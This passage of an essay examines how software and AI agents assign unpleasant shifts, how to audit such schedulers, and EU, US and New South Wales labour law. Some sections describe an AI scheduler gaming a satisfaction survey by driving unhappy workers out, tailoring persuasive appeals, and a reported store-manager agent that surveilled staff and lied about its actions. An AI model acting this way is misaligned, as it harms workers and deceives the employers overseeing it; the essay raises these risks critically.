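3. Let people refuse any shift beyond the share they have agreed to do. Don't use refusals to decide anyone's later offers, pay or choice of shifts.
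4. Among the remaining rosters, choose the one with the lowest sum of cost and burden, counting each point as €10.
5. If several rosters come within 1% of the lowest sum, choose the one that most relieves whoever has carried the most in the running account.

If no roster meets the first three conditions, the program should leave the shift unfilled and alert a named manager.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara's employer uses these instructions for the next four weeks. There are four shifts of each kind to fill, and the wages are the same whoever works them. Without the cap, Ana would do all twelve shifts, for a total of 36 points. With the cap, the lowest possible total is 45, which two rosters achieve.

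| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First roster | 4 nights, 3 weekends (17) | 1 weekend, 1 clean-up (13) | 3 clean-ups (15) |
| Second roster | 4 nights, 2 weekends, 1 clean-up (18) | 2 weekends (12) | 3 clean-ups (15) |

If Ana has carried the most in the past, the program picks the first roster.

Several of these choices are debatable. A cap of 18 points for everyone assumes that Ana's points are comparable with Ben's. It also stops Ben from working the shift he minds least every week, because four weekends would give him 24 points. An employer who doubts that the points are comparable could instead cap each person at their own fair share, which over four weeks is 12 points for Ana and 28 each for Ben and Cara. The best roster would then give Ana 11 points, Ben 18 and Cara 20. This raises the total from 45 to 49 but gives Ana at least six fewer points.

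The choice of assignment also depends on the price put on a point of burden. When Ben was behind on his rent and underbid his colleagues, the employer saved €100 and the total burden rose by 12 points, which is worth it at €5 a point but not at €10. The running account has little influence if it only breaks ties. An employer who cares more about long-run equality could give extra weight to the burdens of people with high balances.

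The right to refuse is the hardest part to settle. If it covers every shift, everyone might refuse to do the clean-up. If it covers only extra shifts, Cara can't refuse a regular shift when her child is ill, unless a manager makes an exception.

Cases like this are the best argument for leaving more to judgement. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and healthcare workers have told researchers that staff should settle such conflicts by discussing whose need is greater. A language model can read Cara's explanation, which a formula can't, and the argument gets stronger as models improve. But Ana can check a cap of 18 points by hand, and she can't know in advance how a model will weigh her reasons against Ben's. A sensible compromise would let the system depart from the lowest-sum roster when it can give a reason and the colleagues affected agree, but require it always to respect the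 law, the cap and the right to refuse.

### When a better search makes the measure worse

The points in such a specification are estimates, and a more thorough search makes their errors matter more. Suppose all rosters are equally good, but their estimated totals have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of ten rosters will then look about 15 points better than average, and the best-scoring of a million about 49 points better, although neither is an improvement. Real rosters share many of the same shifts, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller. But a program that searches more rosters is still more likely to choose one that scores well because somebody's burden was underestimated, such as that of a worker who has stopped complaining about night shifts.

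A more capable system may also be able to raise a score without improving the work. Suppose an employer tells it to raise the average score in a staff satisfaction survey. Seven workers answer 8 out of 10 and three answer 2, for an average of 6.2. If the system gives the three unhappy workers such bad hours that they quit, the average rises to 8, though nobody's job has improved. It could also raise the average by sending out the survey only after easy shifts. To prevent this, the employer should have someone other than the system run the survey and include people who have left.

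A rule against using past refusals may not be enough. A system with access to staff messages might predict who will say yes from how quickly people reply or how often they apologise, so the rule should cover these predictions as well as records of refusals.

If the system also writes the requests, it could learn which appeals work on each person. Ana might agree whenever a message mentions a colleague's sick child. The message may be true, but if the system chose it because it works on her, her agreement is weak evidence that she is willing. Either using the same wording for everyone or not rewarding the system for a high acceptance rate would prevent most of this.

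Private circumstances are a harder case because inferring them can help people as well as harm them. If Ben suddenly asks for every extra shift, a system could infer that he needs money and offer him lower pay. If Cara keeps swapping out of heavy work, it could infer that her shoulder has got worse and offer her lighter tasks, but she may not want her employer to know. Letting people disclose such things themselves is better than having software guess.

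Some of these dangers are better supported by evidence than others. Babcock and colleagues observed people sending requests to whoever seemed most likely to agree. Uber's drivers allege that the company sets different rates for different people, which Uber denies. The predictions about surveys and tailored appeals are inferred from what such systems could do, not observed in staff schedulers.

### When the amount of unpleasant work can change

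Assignment alone can't bring the weekly total for Ana, Ben and Cara below 9 points. If a machine did the clean-up, the lowest total would be 5. A system whose objective treats the list of tasks as fixed can therefore miss the largest improvement. At €10 a point, sparing Cara a weekly 5-point clean-up is worth €2,600 a year, before counting any saving in wages. A capable system could regularly report which tasks cause the most burden and what it would cost to redesign or automate them.

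If a program can change the work, the easiest way for it to eliminate burden is to employ nobody. Its specification should therefore include a constraint that protects people's agreed hours and pay while it looks for tasks to remove.

The objective should also account for the work that people like. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, point out that AI may take over enjoyable tasks and leave people to check its output. They asked 200 people to act as managers and assign imaginary projects either to an AI or to a human worker. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy between the AI and the worker, and a score from −100 to 100 for how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than their usual task.

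People's choices fitted a weighted sum of accuracy and the worker's enjoyment. On average, 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the worker had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than usual to be assigned it. People gave more weight to sparing workers an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one, with 3.0 and 4.1 points of enjoyment respectively offsetting one point of accuracy. In a second experiment, with 600 people, the enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose from 3.0 points for low-stakes projects to 6.1 for high-stakes ones.

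The participants took part online, managed no real staff, and received exact scores that no employer has. Still, the results suggest that many people would accept somewhat worse output to spare a worker an unpleasant task. An employer who measures only accuracy and cost would have a different objective from theirs.

### Language models as assigners

Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 language models. Most also took enjoyment into account, but 13 of them traded it against accuracy at a significantly different rate than people did, and eight of those needed more enjoyment to offset a point of accuracy. The stakes affected nearly all the models more than they affected people: 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low, and 19 gave it less when the stakes were high. Five, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker when the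 two aims conflicted at high stakes, in effect switching from a weighted sum to a strict priority for accuracy. A manager who called every task high-stakes could therefore remove workers' enjoyment from the decision without saying so.

The wording of a question can also determine which test of fairness a model applies. In the pirate-treasure study, Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal share of the total or with what others received. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A scheduler might therefore get different answers by asking a model whether Ben's roster is acceptable and whether Ben would trade.

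Han and colleagues also found that about half the time, people accepted shares that met only an approximate standard of fairness, while the most advanced models almost never did. The models' strictness isn't necessarily safer, because a model that accepts only envy-free rosters will reject every option when none is envy-free. Han and colleagues suggest asking models to report the criterion they used. For a roster, the employer can check that report by working out who envies whom, which takes only simple arithmetic.

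Writing an aim into a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will achieve it. Hosseini and Khanna told four models to pursue particular kinds of fairness. When the aim was to minimise inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17% of its answers and the others did worse. In one problem that included money as well as goods, 55% of people used the money to make everyone equally well off, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers. These models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at the calculations, so the failure to reach a stated aim probably matters less now. But models may still differ from people in what they choose by default.

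A simple rule can outperform a language model at keeping track of shares. Shi and colleagues scored allocations by multiplying equality by output per unit of cost. The best of their 20 models scored 30.1. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far, using past performance to break ties, scored 36.5, and random assignment beat 15 of the models. The models could see only the last three rounds, which may have handicapped them. Their allocations also changed for reasons unrelated to the recipients. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations less equal, while threats and temptations in the prompt made them more equal but less efficient.

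None of these experiments assigned unpleasant work to real people, and both studies of dividing treasure and other goods don't show whether models would treat chores the same way. But the experiments support splitting the task between a language model and an ordinary optimisation program. The language model can turn "my shoulder is bad until Friday" into a constraint that Cara confirms, and explain the finished roster to her. The optimisation program can keep the running account and search for the roster, using a written objective that doesn't change with the phrasing of a request.

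### AI agents that employ people

A language model already does most of a manager's job in at least one workplace. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). For a café that Andon Labs runs the same way, an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

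Luna's early scheduling was poor. Moneywise reports that it forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions scheduling mistakes. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna monitored employees and lied about what it had done in the shop.

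In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had since given the worker warnings and extra training. It recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) calls this an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. One of the founders said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had".

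Luna was told only to make a profit and did not drive its staff hard, but the instruction shouldn't get the credit. Luna was lenient partly because its memory failed, and a better model might not have that problem. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal and on Claude Fable 5.2 by December. The workers' main protection comes from Andon Labs, which is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, a constraint that Luna can't trade against profit. One small shop under close public attention is also weak evidence of what a company would do with hundreds of staff and a loss to recover.

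Other agents hire people for single tasks. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid jobs. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but most of the demand so far seems to come from people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, an MIT researcher, analysed 779 listings and found that 87% were labelled "human" and only 72 (9%) named an agent or bot. Nobody can verify the labels from public data.

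The jobs are mostly short and odd. One paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. The task was probably harmless, but a worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't judge whether it might harm someone else.

Hiring by the task also makes it hard to limit a person's burden over time. If someone takes ten unpleasant jobs from ten agents in a week, each agent could keep to a reasonable limit and the total could still be far too high. An agent can't prevent this by itself, because it has no record of the other nine jobs. The platform holds the payments for all ten, so it could track the total.

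## Auditing the assignments and the law that requires it

A limit on each person's total burden only helps if somebody checks it against the work people actually did. An audit compares the software's assignments with the employer's stated objective, then examines what happened to the workers. Workers can be treated badly even when the software follows its instructions perfectly, so the audit needs to check the instructions too.

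### How to audit a scheduler

The auditor starts by collecting the written objective, with all its weights and constraints, and the logs. The logs have to show who was available and qualified for each shift and who worked it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether Ana was given the clean-up when four colleagues could also have done it or was the only person who could. The logs should also include offers, refusals, swaps and managers' changes. A good first test is to rerun the program on an old week. If the result differs from the logged roster, the log may be incomplete, somebody may have changed the settings, or the program may break ties at random.

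The next step is to add up each person's burden over several months, using the shifts they actually worked instead of the published roster. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each worked one shift a week for twelve weeks. Each person's total is twelve shifts under both rosters in this table.

| Burden over twelve weeks | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always on clean-up, Ben on nights, Cara on weekends | 48 | 96 | 84 |
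| Ana always on nights, Ben on weekends, Cara on clean-up | 24 | 72 | 60 |
| Fair share | 36 | 84 | 84 |

Under the first roster, Ana is a third over her fair share, Ben is a seventh over his, and Cara is at hers. Under the second, all three are well below their fair shares. This comparison works even if Ana's points aren't worth the same as Ben's.

If the auditor uses only the program's own points, any mistake in them will carry over into the audit. Some measures don't depend on anyone's ratings, such as hours worked at night, rests of less than eleven hours and the lifting index. The auditor can also ask workers to rate the tasks again in confidence.

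Comparing groups is harder, because people differ in when they can work and what they can do. Suppose a hospital kitchen employs 20 women and 20 men, and in one month the women do 60 clean-ups and the men do 40. The women average three each and the men two. But if clean-ups require hygiene training, and only 15 of the women and 10 of the men have it, trained women and trained men both average four. The program has treated the people it could choose from equally, and the gap comes from the employer's decisions about whom to train. An auditor should report the averages for all staff and for trained staff, because the second alone would hide those decisions.

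A small sample can also mislead. If each shift is equally likely to go to a woman or a man, women will get at least 12 of 20 shifts about a quarter of the time, but at least 120 of 200 only about 0.3% of the time.

The auditor can test whether a particular fact affects assignments by replaying past cases with only that fact changed. In the supermarket, reordering the names would show whether the same person keeps getting the fish counter because she is first on the list. A language model may answer the same case differently each time, so the auditor has to run each version many times. But replays can miss indirect effects. If a program gives the best shifts to people who can come in at short notice, changing Cara's recorded sex will make no difference, even if most of the people who lose out are mothers.

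A replay is also the best test of whether people are penalized for refusing. Suppose Ana refused a night shift in March and then dropped from third to ninth in the queue for day shifts. If deleting the refusal puts her back in third place, the refusal moved her down six places. An auditor who can't run the program can compare the later offers made to people who refused with those made to people who weren't asked. This is weaker evidence, because people who refuse often have less free time and might have received fewer offers anyway.

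Finally, the auditor should compare the assignments with injuries, sick leave and resignations. The comparison should include people who have left, because omitting them can make a harsh roster look mild. A small site usually has too few injuries to judge it by. A site with 50 workers would average 1.5 serious injuries a year at the rate in other companies' warehouses, and about three at Amazon's rate. Even at Amazon's rate, it would have two or fewer in about four years out of ten. The auditor can combine data from several sites or ask workers about pain, which often appears before a recorded injury.

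### What outsiders have found

Workers rarely have the records for a full audit, but some have obtained part of them through the courts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers, most of them working in Britain, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. EU data protection law lets people request their personal data and an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court held that such decisions could include which driver gets which trip. It ordered Uber to explain how it matches drivers with passengers and sets prices, and Ola to explain how it uses profiles of its drivers to allocate work. It also found that people at Uber had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing some drivers. In October 2023 another court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying fully.

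Fewer than twenty drivers brought these cases. A driver's own data can't show whether someone nearby received a better offer. Pooling records helps, as it did in the study by Binns and colleagues, but even the records of 258 drivers don't show everyone Uber could have offered a trip to.

Other investigators have examined the software itself. For a 2023 European Trade Union Institute report, technicians used a courier's account to record the data that Glovo's courier app in Italy sent and received. They found that the app passed couriers' locations to outside companies, even when the couriers weren't working, and they saw signs of a score that couriers couldn't see. The Italian data protection authority also criticised the location tracking in its later decision on Foodinho. This method doesn't need the company's cooperation, but it covers only the data that passes through the phone. Glovo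 assigns orders on its own servers, so the technicians couldn't see how it chose between couriers.

In the United States, workers have built tools mainly to check their pay. When the grocery delivery company Shipt changed its pay formula in 2020, workers and an MIT researcher set up a service that let people text in screenshots of their pay. Records from more than 140 workers showed that about 40% were earning less, while others had gained. Researchers built another tool, FairFare, with a drivers' union in Colorado. It estimates the share of each fare that a ride-hailing company keeps. Forty-five drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips over 18 months, and the union used the data to argue for a 2024 state transparency law.

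People may be more likely to join such projects if they already suspect a problem. The tools also can't detect jobs that never reached the worker. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on online marketplaces for months while client invitations gradually stop, and asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. Nobody tells freelancers when they drop to the fourth page of the search results. To measure how a company divides work, an auditor needs a record of everyone the company considered, and usually only the company has that.

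### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber and Glovo, comes closest to requiring an audit. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Human Rights Watch was still urging them to do so two days before the deadline (*EU*, 2026), and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission repeated the call on the day of the deadline. If a country is late, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

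Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and the main factors behind the systems' decisions, including who gets work. At least every two years, they must evaluate how these decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives. Workers can ask for an explanation and have a person review a decision, normally within two weeks. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. If the workers are employees, platforms must also assess the risk of accidents, stress and physical strain, and may not use these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on them.

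The right to a review helps a rider who knows that something went wrong. The evaluation every two years is more useful for finding patterns, such as the same riders repeatedly getting the longest trips, but the directive doesn't specify how to measure them. The directive also doesn't apply to a hospital or supermarket that assigns shifts to its own staff, even if the software is identical.

### Rules for ordinary employers in the EU

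The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classifies AI that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, notes that the Act imposes fewer obligations on employers who use such systems than on the companies that provide them. Employers mainly have to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short to check who worked the previous Christmas when assigning work for the next one.

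These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The Next Web's *EU employment law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you*. Even then, they won't apply to many scheduling programs. A program that rotates through a list of names isn't AI under the act, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some traditional optimisation methods. The program that gives Ana every shift because her points are lowest might therefore fall outside the act.

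Data protection law applies to almost any roster with names on it, but its special safeguards for automated decisions cover only decisions made without real human involvement. Firms say that such decisions are rare. Courts can check whether this is true, as the Amsterdam court did. But as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection rules and still schedule people unfairly. For example, Ana could receive a complete and accurate copy of her data, which shows that she does all the work.

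Some national laws go further. Since 2021, Spain has required all employers with a works council to tell the council about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The law covers supermarkets as well as delivery apps, but it does not give the council a veto.

The planned Quality Jobs Act could extend similar duties across the EU. On 30 November 2026 the Commission had not yet proposed it, so there is no text to judge. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote then that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) says the aims include making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. In summer 2026 the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws, according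 to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks before introducing it and throughout its use, and to suspend it if it does harm. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) quotes a union official who says that without information "there can be no genuine opportunities to negotiate".

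It's unclear how strongly the European Parliament supports binding rules. Pape says Parliament's December 2025 resolution called for a directive, but Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (2025) reported that members had removed the call for legislation after opposition led by the centre-right. The resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (European Parliament, 2025), still cites the treaty article under which Parliament requests new laws, so its text gives some support to both accounts.

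Even a strong proposal would take years to take effect in workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the national deadline came five years later. On the same timetable, employers would have to comply with the Quality Jobs Act from about the end of 2031.

### Discipline and assignment in the United States

American employers use software to punish workers much more than European ones do, according to figures from the OECD's 2024 survey cited in Stan (2026), *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*.

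| Share of firms using software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content and tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

In Japan, only 1% of firms use software to sanction workers. The OECD attributes the gap between the US and Europe to regulation. That is plausible, but the countries also differ in union strength and management habits. A survey of managers at one point in time can't separate these causes.

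A bad assignment can lead to a sanction. If a warehouse ranks people by speed and always gives Cara the heaviest lists, she will look slow and may get a warning. An auditor should therefore check whether warnings go disproportionately to people with the hardest work.

California's new law covers the warning but not the heavy lists. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. A violation carries a $500 civil penalty. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) quotes a union leader who welcomed the law as one of four that begin to put guardrails on AI at work.

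An earlier version of the bill counted schedules and the assignment of work as employment-related decisions, banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour in order to make such decisions, and covered independent contractors. Legislators removed all three provisions. Governor Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), which may be why legislators narrowed this bill.

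In April, the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) was considering a bill that gave workers access to their own data. The final law narrows this right to a "meaningful, objective description" of the data, which an employee gets only after discipline or dismissal. The description may reveal that a score included idle time, but nobody can use it to recalculate the score.

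A few of the law's general bans still affect assignment. Employers may not use an automated system to break labour or safety laws, to infer characteristics such as disability, or to penalise workers it predicts will exercise their legal rights. It would probably be illegal to give someone worse shifts because a scheduler predicted she would claim sick leave, but legal to do so because she usually agrees to take them.

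California's privacy regulations come closer to covering work assignment. From January 2027, larger businesses must notify employees when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about assigning work, and must explain its use on request. These rules don't apply if a manager genuinely reviews each roster. Other state measures cover warehouse quotas or pay. Federal discrimination and safety laws apply to a program's assignments much as they would to a foreman's.

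### Employers' objections

Audits cost money, and Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, warns in a policy note that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. An audit that takes ten days at €600 a day would cost €12 per worker in a firm with 500 staff but €500 per worker in a shop with twelve. For the shop, it would be enough to count once a year who worked which shifts and discuss the results with the staff. A single audit by the software's vendor for all customers would be cheaper still, but the vendor doesn't know which tasks and weights each shop has entered.

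The note also points out that job quality is hard to assess, and BusinessEurope was sceptical about a framework for monitoring it in its response to the Commission. The difficulty is a good reason not to give every job in Europe a single official score. An audit doesn't need such a score, because it can count short rests or compare each person's burden with their own fair share.

Companies often say their algorithms are trade secrets. Uber and Ola both argued this in Amsterdam, and the court did not accept it as a reason to withhold an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person affected may see. Workers seldom need the source code. Ana needs to know that the program minimises total burden, what points it gives her,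 and that it has no cap. A delivery platform has a better case for keeping its demand forecasts secret, because a competitor could use them.

The fear of gaming is partly justified, because Cara can avoid work by exaggerating her points once she knows how the program uses them. Keeping individual ratings confidential and fixing everyone's workload would limit this without hiding the objective. Other kinds of gaming do no harm. For example, a published score might lead riders to cancel a day ahead instead of not turning up, which is what the company wanted.

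Employers can also game an audit. If the audit uses Eurofound's minimum of two hours after 10 p.m. for night work, an employer could end late shifts at 11:55 p.m. and report no night work. The auditor should keep some measures secret until the employer has handed over the logs.

### Whether any law says how to divide the work

New South Wales has gone furthest in regulating assignment directly. In February 2026, the Australian state passed an act on "digital work systems", a term it defines broadly enough to include any algorithm. Businesses must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. The lower house's version, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), required them to consider whether the allocation leads to "excessive or unreasonable workloads".

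Union officials with a permit will be able to require help with inspecting the software if they suspect a breach, after giving between 48 hours and 14 days' notice. They can already inspect it, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains, but they are unlikely to learn much from an unfamiliar scheduling program without help. The main duties were not yet in force when SafeWork NSW published *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, because the regulator first had to issue guidelines on inspections.

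Suppose a program gives Ana all three shifts every week, within the legal limits on hours, and she wants this to change.

| Law | What Ana could get |
|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | An explanation and a review, if she works through a platform |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice and human oversight, if the program counts as high-risk AI |
| EU data protection law | Her data, and an explanation if no person really made the decision |
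| California's SB 947 | Nothing, unless she faces discipline or the program breaks another law |
| California's privacy regulations, from 2027 | Notice and an explanation, if the program largely replaces a manager |
| New South Wales act, once in force | Protection if the workload endangers her health |

None of these laws requires Ben or Cara to do any of the work. Discrimination law might require it if Ana got the shifts because of her sex, or if a neutral rule put women at a particular disadvantage. Limits on working time and rules on rest cap what one person can do, regardless of how little her colleagues do. So the law can rule out some of the worst assignments, but the employer still chooses between the smallest total, the worst-off rule and an envy-free roster.

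A good reason not to write one distribution into law is that a ward where several nurses prefer nights needs a different roster from one where nobody does. A law could instead require large employers to state their objective and show each worker how her share of nights, short rests and heavy work compares with the range for her team. Everyone in Ana's team of three can already see who does the work, but a guard with 500 colleagues across a region would need the comparison.
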